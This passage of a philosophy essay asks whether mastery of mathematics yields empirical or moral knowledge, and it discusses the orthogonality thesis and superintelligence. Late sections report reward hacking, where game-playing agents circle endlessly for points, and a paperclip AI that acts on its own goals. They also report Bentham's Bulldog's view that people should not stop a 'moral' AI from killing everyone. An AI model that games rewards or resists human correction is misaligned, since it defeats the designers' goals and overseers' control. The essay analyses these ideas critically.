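The multiplication is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's own example. It holds in all eight worlds, so learning it rules none of them out. The same is true of every other theorem, so learning all of mathematics rules none out either. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagine an "ideal" receiver that has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics, and they count its empirical knowledge separately. This receiver would need the census as much as anyone else to find out which world is actual.

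Step 2 counts against step 5, because theorems are true in every possible world and so can't help anyone pick out the actual one.

Someone who rejects step 2 can't use the figure of zero unchanged. If Hartry Field is right that numbers don't exist but could have, then learning that they don't exist rules out some possibilities. But on his view nothing else depends on whether numbers exist, so every combination of ages would still be possible.

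A statement can also score zero without being mathematical, as "Water is H₂O" does if Kripke is right. Complete knowledge of mathematics would therefore leave out some necessary truths as well as all the contingent ones. (Basic moral principles may be necessary too, in which case this measure does not distinguish them from theorems.)

The calculation assumes that the eight worlds are equally likely, and mathematics does not supply that assumption. On equal weights, learning that Ada and Ben are young leaves two worlds, and Cleo is as likely to be old as young. Carnap and Bar-Hillel point out that anyone who uses these weights can learn nothing about the next case from experience, so they reject them as a final method for science. Suppose instead that the two worlds where everyone is in the same age group get a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six get 1/12 each. The probability that Cleo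 is young, given that Ada and Ben are, becomes

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = \frac{3}{4}$$

which is also the answer from Laplace's rule. A mathematician can work out what follows from either set of weights, but which set suits real communities depends on whether people of similar ages tend to live together.

### Whether space is Euclidean

Geometry shows what has to be added before mathematics applies to the world. In *Geometry and Experience*, Einstein (1921) observed that people esteem mathematics above other sciences because its propositions are certain, while new facts may overthrow those of any other science. He asked whether people could then discover the properties of real things just by thinking. He answered that mathematical statements are certain only so far as they are not about reality.

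Take the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°. To apply it to a triangle made of light rays between three mountain tops, a surveyor needs a second premise:

1. If lines obey Euclid's axioms, the angles of any triangle they form add up to 180°.
2. Light rays between these mountains obey Euclid's axioms.
3. So the angles of this triangle add up to 180°.

The first premise is pure mathematics and holds whatever space is like. The second is a claim about light and space. If careful measurements gave a different sum, the surveyor would have to give up the second premise but could keep the first. Butterfield (2014) says in *Our Mathematical Universe?* that rulers and protractors reveal the geometry of physical space.

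Physicists now think the second premise is false, though the error is far too small to notice on a mountain. According to general relativity, which many observations support, massive bodies curve the space around them. Isaac Newton, who was excellent at geometry, assumed that physical space was Euclidean. His mistake was about physical space rather than geometry, and he could not have found it by proving more theorems.

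Henri Poincaré argued that observation alone can't settle whether physical space is Euclidean, because people could always keep Euclid's geometry by changing their physics, for example by supposing that some force bends light or shrinks rulers. He may be right that no measurement tests a geometry by itself. But measurements can still show that Euclid's geometry and the usual account of light are not both true of physical space, and no mathematical proof could have shown that.

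### The scandal of deduction

This may seem to prove too much. If theorems carry no information, then Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture taught mathematicians nothing, which is absurd.

The difficulty applies to all deduction. In a valid argument, the premises already rule out every world that the conclusion rules out. So the conclusion adds nothing to them, and it is hard to see why anyone would draw it. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* suggests that philosophers accepted that conclusions add nothing because this explains why valid arguments never lead from truth to falsehood.

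A related problem is logical omniscience. On a common account, someone knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with what they know. A theorem is true in every world, so on this account everybody knows every theorem and also knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel expected this complaint. They allowed that "17 × 19 = 323" might carry a great deal of what they called psychological information for some people. They compared their ideal receiver to the ideal gas of physics, which is useful even though no actual gas is ideal. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not explain what a real person gets from a proof.

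Hintikka's own answer was that a person begins with many descriptions of how things might be, some of which contain contradictions that are hard to see. Deduction exposes and removes the contradictory ones, and the person thereby gains what Hintikka called surface information. His measure depends on how deeply a statement nests words like "every" and "some", so it assigns no gain to arguments that use only "and", "or" and "not".

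Those arguments can be hard to check too. One can always test them by trying every combination of true and false for their simple statements, but 100 simple statements have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than 10³⁰. Nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (Floridi and D'Agostino, 2009) argues that this difficulty conflicts with the idea that a conclusion is simply contained in its premises. It proposes a series of weaker logics, each of which a computer can handle efficiently, though the later ones need more computing power.

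### Stalnaker's reply

Robert Stalnaker keeps the idea that a claim's content is the set of possible worlds it rules out. On his view, all necessary truths have the same content, and someone who learns a theorem learns that a certain sentence expresses a necessary truth. That fact is contingent, because the sentence could have meant something else.

The reply works well for "Hesperus is Phosphorus". In some possible worlds, the bright object in the evening sky is not the bright object in the morning sky, and people who introduced the two names as we did would say something false with that sentence. By ruling out those worlds, astronomers learned something about the actual one.

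This explanation works less well for multiplication. A schoolchild may know what every digit means and how the notation works, and still not know whether 17 × 19 is 323. Those facts about language already imply that the sentence "17 × 19 = 323" is true, so the child does not know a consequence of what they already know. The problem of logical omniscience therefore returns, this time for knowledge about sentences. Stalnaker also suggested that people hold beliefs in separate compartments and combine them through deduction. This seems closer to what happens in a long calculation, although it does not explain why some combinations take centuries to find.

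None of these accounts makes the theorem informative about the village. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication treats both 323 and 333 as possible answers, though only one ever was. Multiplying rules out the wrong answer, but all eight combinations of ages remain possible.

Proofs may also teach people why something is true. *How can necessary facts call for explanation?* (2021) argues that some mathematical facts call for explanation even though they could not have been otherwise, and that a fact can call for explanation without being improbable. If we measured learning by counting the possible worlds it rules out, we would miss this kind of learning too.

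### Probabilities for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which develops a theory of how confident to be in a conjecture before anyone has proved it, begins by describing two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. The computer's input might depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, or it might be calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which nobody has worked out. Thinking for longer can settle the question about π, but it can't reveal how the coin landed.

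Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from anything at all, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a statement is always at least as probable as any statement that implies it:

$$\text{If } A \Rightarrow B, \text{ then } \Pr(A) \leq \Pr(B).$$

So anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would have to be certain about the digit, which is the probabilistic form of logical omniscience.

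Garrabrant and colleagues replace the requirement with a weaker one, which they explain using a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the price of each share, and a price of 30 cents means it gives the statement a probability of 30 per cent. Traders buy and sell the shares while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

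Suppose the reasoner kept setting a price of 30 cents on claims that some late digit of π is a 7. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold a share in each claim would collect 30 cents every time and pay out a dollar about one time in ten. The trader would make an average of 20 cents a share, and the total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor can't allow this, so if it has no quick way to predict the digits, its prices settle near 10 cents. It can therefore assign sensible probabilities to digits that nobody has calculated.

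The same condition makes its probabilities consistent in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that meets it, but they say the program is impractical. It wastes computing resources, and their results guarantee good behaviour only eventually, with weak bounds on how long that may take.

Independent statements such as the continuum hypothesis need separate treatment because they can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a market that paid out only on proofs would price statements by whether they are provable rather than whether they are true. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares across every assignment of true and false that fits basic logic and the theorems proved so far. A share in the hypothesis and a share in its negation are then together worth a dollar, so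 an unprovable statement can have a price above zero.

Logical induction gives a good account of what limited reasoners gain by thinking, but thinking alone can't answer a question about a coin toss the way it can answer one about π. A logical inductor that never saw the coin, or anything the coin affected, could think forever without finding out how it landed.

### What calculation gets out of data

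Once there are some data, calculation can reveal contingent facts that nobody has observed. Suppose the census taker lost the forms but remembers two things:

1. Exactly two of the three people are young.
2. Ada and Ben are in the same age group.

The first fact leaves three worlds, each with one old person. The second fact rules out the two where that person is Ada or Ben, because Ada and Ben would then be in different age groups. So Cleo must be old, although neither fact mentions her and nobody has looked at her form.

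The conclusion can be contingent because the premises are. The step from premises to conclusion is pure logic and holds in every world, including those where a premise is false and Cleo is young. The first fact alone would leave open which of the three was old, and no further reasoning could settle it.

In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. He later used much the same method to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by a planet close to the Sun, which some people called Vulcan, but no such planet exists. Newton's law of gravitation, which he used both times, is not accurate enough that close to the Sun, and general relativity explains Mercury's orbit without another planet.

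The original inference seems partly right, because an AI that is very good at mathematics could learn far more from a set of observations than people have. How much it learned would still depend on the observations and on premises like Newton's law.

### If every mathematical structure is real

The argument so far has assumed that mathematics describes what all worlds share, and that something else makes one of them actual. In *The Mathematical Universe*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2007) denies this and argues that the physical world is itself a mathematical structure, a set of abstract objects with relations between them. He reasons that if the world does not depend on people, a complete description of it must make sense to aliens or supercomputers that lack human concepts like "particle". Such a description would mention only objects and relations, and he thinks that whatever it describes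 is a mathematical structure.

He also claims that every mathematical structure exists physically, each as a universe with its own laws. An "infinitely intelligent mathematician" could then in principle work out everything about every universe, including what its inhabitants experience. If he is right, knowing all of mathematics seems to be enough to know what exists.

Butterfield thinks the argument confuses two meanings of "is". He accepts that all pure mathematical structures exist, and that the physical world is an instance of one. His family is likewise an instance of the property of having more than two members, but it is not that property. Physical things have masses and temperatures, whereas a pure structure has only the features its rules give it. Tegmark answers that if the world matches a structure exactly, there is no meaningful difference between them, and any extra non-mathematical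 features could have no observable effects. The disagreement is hard to settle, since Butterfield could reply that mass is such a feature and that we observe it all the time.

Even if Tegmark is right, an agent would still need to find out where it is. Suppose all eight versions of the village are equally real. Ada can no longer ask which one is actual, but she still needs the same three bits to find out which one she lives in. The infinitely intelligent mathematician would know that it is raining in Paris in one universe and dry in another, but would have to look out of the window to find out which universe they were in.

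Tegmark himself accepts this. He says the equations physicists seek would only identify the structure we inhabit, "like a multiversal telephone number", and he allows that we may be unable to determine which one it is. *Shut up and calculate* (2007) describes the remaining task as finding out which part of the mathematical cosmos we live in.

He also explains why knowing the whole could be much easier than knowing one's place in it. A very short program can print all the whole numbers in order, but specifying a typical thousand-digit number takes about 3,300 bits. In the same way, a few equations might describe a vast collection of universes, while a full description of our observable universe might take 10¹⁰⁰ bits, most of them needed only to identify which universe it is.

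Mathematics alone does not tell us how likely we are to be in one universe rather than another. Tegmark expects us to live in a typical universe among those that contain observers. If someone could calculate how much dark matter a typical observer finds, astronomers could compare the result with their measurements. But the calculation requires a rule for weighting infinitely many universes, and mathematics does not supply the weights, just as it did not in the village. One rule Tegmark considers gives more weight to structures with shorter descriptions, but he admits that it depends on the code used to write the descriptions and that no code is obviously the right one. Even someone who had the right weights would know only what most observers see, and would still not know what is outside the window.

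## Whether a mind that is right about mathematics would be right about morality

An AI could learn whether it was raining in Paris by looking out of a window there, but it could not learn whether torture is wrong that way. Moral knowledge may therefore need something other than observation.

Most everyday moral judgements combine a principle with a fact. Whether Tom did wrong by taking a coat depends on whose coat it was, which somebody has to find out, and on a principle, perhaps that people should not take other people's belongings without a good excuse. Moral realists hold that some principles are true whatever anyone thinks, and usually that the most basic ones are true in every possible world. Two worlds could not be exactly alike in what happened, who suffered and why, yet differ in whether an act was wrong. It is also hard to think of an experiment that would test a basic moral principle.

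If moral realists are right, a basic moral principle is necessary and a priori, just as "there is no largest prime" is. It would then hold in all eight versions of the village, so an AI would not need the census to learn it. Morality is therefore the best case for inferring that an AI that gets mathematics right is also right about something else.

### Bentham's Bulldog's argument

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog draws the inference openly in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum post from 2023. He imagines an AI clever enough to take over the world and turn it into paperclips, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's stock example of a pointless goal. Such an AI would have to know calculus, and would surely know that there are no married bachelors. Bentham's Bulldog thinks these facts are "non-natural", meaning roughly that they are not among the things science studies.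 He thinks moral facts are non-natural too. His argument goes like this:

1. There are moral facts, and they are non-natural, like mathematical facts.
2. A superintelligent AI would know the mathematical facts.
3. An AI that can find non-natural mathematical facts can find non-natural moral facts.
4. So a superintelligent AI would know the moral facts.
5. A fully rational agent acts on the moral facts it knows.
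6. So a superintelligent AI would act morally.

He gives moral realism a probability of about 85 per cent. If it is false, he thinks there is about an even chance that people should still act as though it were true, because nothing would matter in that case. He therefore adds half of the remaining 15 per cent, which gives a 92.5 per cent probability that people should act as though realism were true. The probability that it is true remains about 85 per cent. An AI can't discover moral facts if there are none, even if it is sensible for people to act as though there were.

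The argument depends mostly on line 3. As Eklund (2020) notes in *The Normative Pluriverse*, philosophers usually explain "non-natural" by saying what such facts are not. Two subjects can share a negative feature without requiring the same ability. For example, nobody can observe the remote past or the remote future, but good historians are not always good forecasters.

Bentham's Bulldog would reply that a superintelligence reasons well in general, so it would be as strange for it to reason badly only about what is worth doing as it would be for it to reason badly only about black holes. However, an AI with false beliefs about black holes would make predictions that failed, whereas an AI that wrongly thought paperclips were valuable need not make any false predictions, so nothing would force it to notice the mistake.

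### The man who does not care about future Tuesdays

His main example of learning by reflection what is worth wanting comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He is not confused about the calendar or about what pain is like.

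Bentham's Bulldog thinks a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference and lose this indifference. He concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would likewise lose its interest in paperclips.

But the man's preferences conflict over time, while those of an AI that always wants paperclips don't. On Monday he would pay a pound to exchange a headache on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay far more to reverse the exchange, leaving him with the original headache and less money. We can call him irrational because he pays to undo his own choice, without assuming that anything is objectively worth wanting.

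Bostrom repeats Parfit's example but takes no position on whether the man is irrational. He needs only the weaker claim that such a man could be intelligent.

### Aaronson's appeal to education

Scott Aaronson relies more on history in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He accepts that a superintelligence obsessed with paperclips could exist, since some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and good goals rarely diverge this much unless something has caused them to. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", a reference to the right angle at which orthogonal lines meet.

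Aaronson argues that anyone who accepts the practical version can't regard education as a means of moral improvement, because education would only make people better at getting what they already wanted. He thinks it has also improved what they want, and he credits it with helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. He treats the Second World War as a test, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted more of the best scientists and thinkers.

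A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post gave the usual answer, which is that most people already have some moral goals and knowledge helps them act on them. A child who learns that stealing hurts its victims may stop stealing, but a psychopath who learns the same thing may not. On this view, education improves people's behaviour without giving them new final goals, and it would make an AI that wanted paperclips better at making them.

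The war is weak evidence too. Many of the scientists on Aaronson's list were refugees from the Nazis or people the Nazis would have persecuted, so they had reasons to join the Allies whether or not their intelligence had improved their morals. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong names four scientists who behaved in evil ways: Oswald Teichmüller, Philipp Lenard, Ted Kaczynski and Shirō Ishii. Teichmüller, a committed Nazi, and Kaczynski, who killed people with bombs he sent by post, were both gifted mathematicians. Four examples can't show how common such cases are, but they do show that mathematical talent doesn't guarantee good morals.

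### Mathematics as a companion in guilt

Companions-in-guilt arguments support the comparison in line 1. Critics of moral realism often complain that nobody can see or measure wrongness, that moral disagreements never end, and that moral facts seem to cause nothing. Defenders who use a companions-in-guilt argument reply that the same complaints apply to mathematics, since nobody can see the number 7 either. If these complaints don't justify rejecting realism about numbers, they don't justify rejecting it about morality.

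In *Morality and Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane compares the two at length and concludes that there is "no epistemological ground" for being a realist about mathematics and an anti-realist about morality. In his view, mathematical axioms are no more self-evident or provable than moral principles.

A mathematical proof starts from axioms, and a philosopher can also give a valid proof that starts from moral principles, so proof alone doesn't seem to set mathematics apart. Everyone who checks the philosopher's proof can agree that the conclusion follows and still reject that conclusion, just as the two provers with rival axioms could check each other's work.

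Not all mathematical axioms are obvious. "It is wrong to torture a child for fun" seems at least as obvious as Hamkins's principle that larger sets have more subsets, and probably more obvious than the axiom of choice.

The philosopher Paul Horwich thinks mathematics still differs from morality because scientists use it to explain what they observe. That gives people a reason to believe it, and nobody has found comparable support for moral beliefs. He limits this argument to mathematics that can be read as describing physical things, as general relativity's geometry describes spacetime.

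Clarke-Doane replies that modern physics offers no clear line between physical and mathematical things. In the standard theory of particles, each point of spacetime comes with "internal" spaces, and the curvature of these spaces affects how charged particles behave. One can call the internal spaces physical, but explaining how people could know about them is no easier than explaining how they know about numbers.

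This reply weakens Horwich's distinction, though scientific success still seems to give arithmetic and calculus some support that moral principles lack. Even a successful companions-in-guilt argument would not establish line 3. It would show that belief in moral facts is no less defensible than belief in mathematical ones, but not that whoever is good at finding facts of one kind is good at finding the other. Clarke-Doane's version makes the connection look weaker, because it concerns how people choose axioms, and an AI could prove thousands of theorems without choosing any axioms.

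### Why mathematics does not supply moral premises

Valid reasoning never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but it does not supply its own premises. A short argument shows that mathematics can't supply moral premises.

Let Γ be the axioms of mathematics, and let *W* stand for "is wrong", a word that does not occur in them. In formal logic, a proof remains valid if one takes a word that the axioms do not mention and puts another expression of the same kind in its place throughout. So suppose there were a proof from Γ that lying is wrong. Putting "is not wrong" in place of "is wrong" would turn it into an equally good proof that lying is not wrong:

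$$\text{If } \Gamma \vdash W(\text{lying}), \text{ then } \Gamma \vdash \neg W(\text{lying}).$$

The axioms would then prove a contradiction. If mathematics is consistent, no such proof exists.

The axioms do prove "2 + 2 = 4 or lying is wrong", but only because 2 + 2 = 4, and they prove "2 + 2 = 4 or lying is not wrong" for the same reason. The demonstration still works if Γ contains physics, history and the results of every census, as long as *W* does not occur in any of it. This is one precise version of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

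So an AI needs moral premises from somewhere, and different premises lead to different conclusions. Suppose that the only way to save five people is to kill one. A reasoner who starts from a principle about saving lives can argue:

1. One ought to do whatever saves the most lives.
2. Killing this person would save the most lives.
3. So one ought to kill this person.

A reasoner who starts from a prohibition can argue:

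1. One ought never to kill an innocent person.
2. This person is innocent.
3. So one ought not to kill this person.

Both arguments are valid, and a program like Lean's kernel would accept both proofs. Both reasoners might be perfect at mathematics. Another reader of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* compared the assumptions behind human morality to Euclid's postulates, which turned out not to be the only possible ones. The reader thought an intelligent being with other assumptions could derive a consistent morality that people would find evil.

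A realist can answer that good moral thinking involves more than deduction. Philosophers test a principle by its implications. The principle about saving the most lives implies that a surgeon should kill a healthy patient if the organs would save five others. Most people find this unacceptable and revise the principle. Similarly, Russell said that people accept the axioms of mathematics because their consequences look right. So a mathematician who chooses axioms well seems to exercise the kind of judgement that ethics needs.

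An AI that is good at mathematics could find contradictions in people's moral beliefs that nobody had noticed, and it could trace the consequences of a principle further than any philosopher has. However, finding a contradiction does not show which belief to give up. If a principle implies killing a patient, someone has to judge whether that is worse than abandoning the principle, and that judgement is a moral belief. Machine-checked proofs show how good AI systems are at mathematics, but they do not test judgements like this, because people had already settled on the axioms.

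### Berry's objection and the missing arithmetic

Pluralists about sets answer the Benacerraf–Field challenge by saying that people would have had true beliefs even if they had chosen other axioms. Clarke-Doane reports that many philosophers doubt that moral realists can give the same answer. Even if two moral codes are each true of their own kind of "ought", people still have to decide whether to kill one person to save five. He cites Sharon Berry and Silvia Jonas for the view that realism about mathematics is therefore easier to defend than realism about morality.

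Berry's proposal in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt* (2018) relies on the structuralist idea that mathematics is about patterns. Someone who can tell which patterns are logically coherent knows a good deal about what mathematics describes, so explaining mathematical knowledge mostly requires explaining knowledge of logic. She sees no promising way to explain moral knowledge similarly. According to moral realists, a moral code can be coherent and still be wrong.

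Realists can reply that knowledge of logic needs explaining too. Clarke-Doane quotes Joshua Schechter, who finds it striking that people are reliable about logic and thinks nobody has a clear explanation for it. Berry's approach may therefore replace one hard problem with another, but it would still leave morality with a problem that mathematics does not have.

Some moral realists accept pluralism. Clarke-Doane's examples include T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that a way of talking about reasons is true as long as it is well defined and coherent and does not conflict with other subjects such as science. Pluralism would make moral beliefs easier to get right, but it would not reassure anyone about AI, because a machine with a coherent but terrible code might be right about its own kind of "ought".

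No moral principle plays the role that arithmetic plays for pluralists, either. They need a single arithmetic to say which theories are consistent, but nobody needs a moral principle to say which moral codes are consistent. Nearly everyone accepts that pain is bad, much as they accept that 2 + 2 = 4, but the agreement about pain may come from a shared evolutionary history, and we can still describe a moral code that denies pain is bad.

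Reasoning may have norms of its own. Even a person who argues that there are no norms seems to expect others to believe what the evidence supports. If so, a good reasoner needs at least one "ought". But a reasoner can follow the norm of believing what the evidence supports without having any view about cruelty.

### Intelligence and final goals

An AI that discovered the moral truth might still not act on it. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom introduced in 2012, allows for this because, on this thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

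Armstrong points out that the thesis is false when taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be less intelligent would not stay very intelligent for long, and an agent could not function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

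His argument begins with algorithms that maximise a reward. Whatever the goal, as long as one can measure progress towards it, one can give the algorithm rewards for achieving it. The best such algorithm in theory, AIXI, would need infinite computing power. But Armstrong asks what someone would have to believe in order to say that no efficient agent with some goal *G* could exist in the real world. Among other things, they would have to believe that:

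- A society that badly wanted to build an efficient agent with goal *G* would fail even if it had a million years and enormous resources.
- No pattern of rewards and no course of evolution could produce such an agent.
- A well-resourced human society that badly wanted to achieve *G* could not do so.

He finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks the one about human society contradicts everything we know about people. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* has a simpler example. If aliens credibly offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them.

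This example shows that being skilled at a task doesn't depend on the task being worthwhile. It may not show anything about final goals, since the people in the story want the money. Bentham's Bulldog could agree that an intelligent being can make paperclips for some further reason and still deny that, after enough thought, it would want them for their own sake. Armstrong leaves moral realism aside because philosophers interpret it in conflicting ways and no experiment can currently settle the dispute. He draws the practical lesson that designers can't rely on an AI being moral just because it is intelligent.

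### Whether knowing what is right is enough to act on it

Realists have several reasons to expect a superintelligence to act on the moral truth. Dung replies to three of them in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a paper in *Analysis*.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung agrees that it could but denies that it would have a motive to change its goals. If it wants only paperclips, it will judge a change of goal by how many paperclips would result, and giving up the goal would usually result in fewer.

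People do change their goals. Dung suggests that the human equivalent of a final goal is a basic drive, such as the need for food, which people do not revise. Hunger strikers are a possible counterexample, though they presumably still want to eat. He also suggests, more convincingly, that humans and AI systems may differ. Training may fix an AI's goals by a process that does not depend on its reasoning.

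Peter Railton notes that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits as well as moral ones, which he thinks suggests that people learn to respond to evidence and to moral considerations together. If so, an AI with high general intelligence might develop moral responsiveness by default. Dung replies that moral understanding is different from moral motivation, so an AI could write excellent ethics papers without caring about their conclusions. This shows that Railton's evidence does not prove a moral superintelligence is inevitable, but Railton never claimed that it did. Experiments are needed to find out whether the two kinds of learning go together in AI systems.

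Olle Häggström describes the most direct argument that moral knowledge leads to action. He combines moral realism with the claim that people can know moral truths and with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and be motivated to do it.

Both premises have considerable support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are practically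 rational or psychologically normal, and a superintelligence might be neither.

Dung's main reply is that even the strong form of internalism concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists allow that such a person could exist, but they say she is not making a genuine moral judgement when she calls something wrong. They would say the same about a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung observes is not comforting.

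A realist might answer that such an AI lacks some moral knowledge that a real superintelligence would have. But if knowing that killing is wrong requires some motivation not to kill, then high intelligence is not enough to show that an AI has this knowledge. The AI might predict every sincere moral judgement people would make without making one itself.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that clever people sometimes act badly because they are weak-willed or have not understood Parfit's arguments, and that a fully rational AI would have neither problem. This may be true if "fully rational" includes wanting what is worth wanting, but then skill at mathematics is poor evidence that an AI is fully rational. He also accepts that if killing everyone were objectively good, a moral AI would do it, and he thinks people should not try to prevent it. So even if his argument succeeds, people would be safe only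 if it is objectively better to keep them alive.

Current AI research gives Dung some further support. In reinforcement learning, designers choose what to reward and the system learns to get the reward. Some game-playing systems have become very good at something pointless, moving in circles forever, because it scored higher than playing the game as its designers intended. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have.

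### Clarke-Doane's radicalised open question

In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that a person could know every non-moral fact about an action, such as how much happiness it would cause, and still wonder whether it was good. Clarke-Doane goes further. He thinks even someone with no weakness of will could know that an action was good, and that they ought to do it, and still wonder whether to do it.

Clarke-Doane uses a rule of logic called weakening, which says that adding a premise never spoils a valid argument:

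$$\text{If } A \vdash C, \text{ then } A, B \vdash C.$$

His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that knowing you ought to kill the one to save the five settles whether to do it.
2. Define another notion, "ought*", which also ranks actions but by which you ought* not to kill the one.
3. By weakening, knowing that you ought to kill the one and ought* not to would also settle the matter.
4. But it does not, because you can still ask whether to do what you ought or what you ought*.
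5. So knowing that you ought to kill the one did not settle it either.

Once someone knows that the parallel postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, there is nothing more to ask about it as pure mathematics. Morality differs because someone who knows both what they ought to do and what they ought* to do still has to decide how to act.

Clarke-Doane admits that the law of weakening does not strictly apply, because "whether to kill the one" is a decision rather than a statement. This may matter more than he allows. Knowing that a train leaves at nine can settle when to set off, even if learning that an earlier train is running would reopen the question.

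One might object that "ought" is special and "ought*" is an invention. Clarke-Doane replies that if being special is not itself a matter of what one should do, then learning that "ought" is special does not settle what to do, any more than learning that it is brown would. If it is a matter of what one should do, then "ought*" is special*, and one still has to decide whether to follow "ought" or "ought*".

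Sarah McGrath objects that some facts clearly do settle such questions, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Clarke-Doane answers that a person can accept the premises of an argument and still ask whether to draw the conclusion, as Lewis Carroll's tortoise did. If he is right, mathematics also has a gap between accepting premises and drawing conclusions. An AI that proves theorems draws conclusions because its designers built or trained it to, and something would similarly have to make it act on its moral beliefs.

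McGrath also suggests that "ought" may have no rivals, just as some philosophers think there could be nothing almost like consciousness. Clarke-Doane thinks the question of what to do would remain even then. To decide whether to help a drowning child, a person needs to know that the child is drowning and that they can help, but not that helping would be good. McGrath proposes that moral theories might explain why certain things are the things to do. Clarke-Doane objects that this would make ethics no more practical than sociology.

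### Eklund's normative pluriverse

Eklund thinks Clarke-Doane has noticed something important but described it badly. Eklund defines "ought+" so that people ought+ to do everything they ought to do except help someone cross the street on a Thursday. This notion exists, but nobody who sees an old man at a crossing on a Thursday will hesitate because of it. So the mere existence of rivals to "ought" does not reopen any question, since people may care about what they ought to do and not about what they ought+ to do.

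Eklund also doubts that Clarke-Doane can explain what it means to "settle" what to do. If settling a question requires being motivated to act, many philosophers already accept that moral knowledge may not settle it. If a question is settled when a person reaches the last conclusion in their reasoning, "I ought to do this" can be that conclusion. And if "ought" has rivals, Eklund sees no principled reason why "what to do" should not have one too, "what to do*". Clarke-Doane can insist that settling what to do is an act and not a belief, but this seems to return him to the familiar point about motivation.

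Eklund's own version begins with a community whose language is much like English. Its members use the word "ought" to decide how to act, exactly as English speakers do, but their word applies to different actions. Eklund calls a word's use in deciding how to act its normative role. A normative pluriverse, in the sense he thinks matters, contains several properties that words with the same normative role could pick out. On this account, "ought+" is a problem only if a word with the same normative role as "ought" could mean it.

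It then seems reasonable to ask whether to act on our "ought" or theirs, but the question is hard to state. If we ask which one we ought to use, the answer is presumably ours, and if they ask which one they ought* to use, the answer is presumably theirs. Putting the question in purely descriptive terms changes the subject. Eklund claims only that some realists, whom he calls "ardent", must think there is a real question here with a correct answer.

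A realist could avoid the problem by arguing that a word's normative role determines what it refers to. The other community's "ought" would then apply to the same actions as ours, and its members would have false moral beliefs. This would restore the idea that at most one side can be right. But the realist would still have to explain how anyone, human or machine, could tell which side was right.

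### The debate on the forums since 2025

In a later post named after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson concedes that they saw further ahead than he did and that he should update his views. He does not say there that he has accepted the orthogonality thesis, and he announces a debate about it with Soares. Bentham's Bulldog's argument also came up again in 2025, in discussions such as *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*.

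The forum post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) argues against the thesis without relying on moral realism. It accepts that a brilliant mind devoted to paperclips could exist, but argues that such a goal would be unlikely to last in an AI that had to compete with others and kept redesigning itself. As the AI's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have to do this work and might win. The post compares this with human history, in which an urge to explore the next valley grew into a wish to map the radiation left over from the early universe.

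This is consistent with Armstrong, who was concerned with which agents could exist, not which would survive. But it challenges the strong form of the thesis that Arbital describes, which holds that an intelligent agent can have a strange goal with no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The argument is speculative, and the post acknowledges that an AI with a foolish goal might defeat all its rivals before selection had any effect. One reader pointed out that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few clever ones. The post says its view would lose support if increasingly capable models kept to the exact goals they were trained on.

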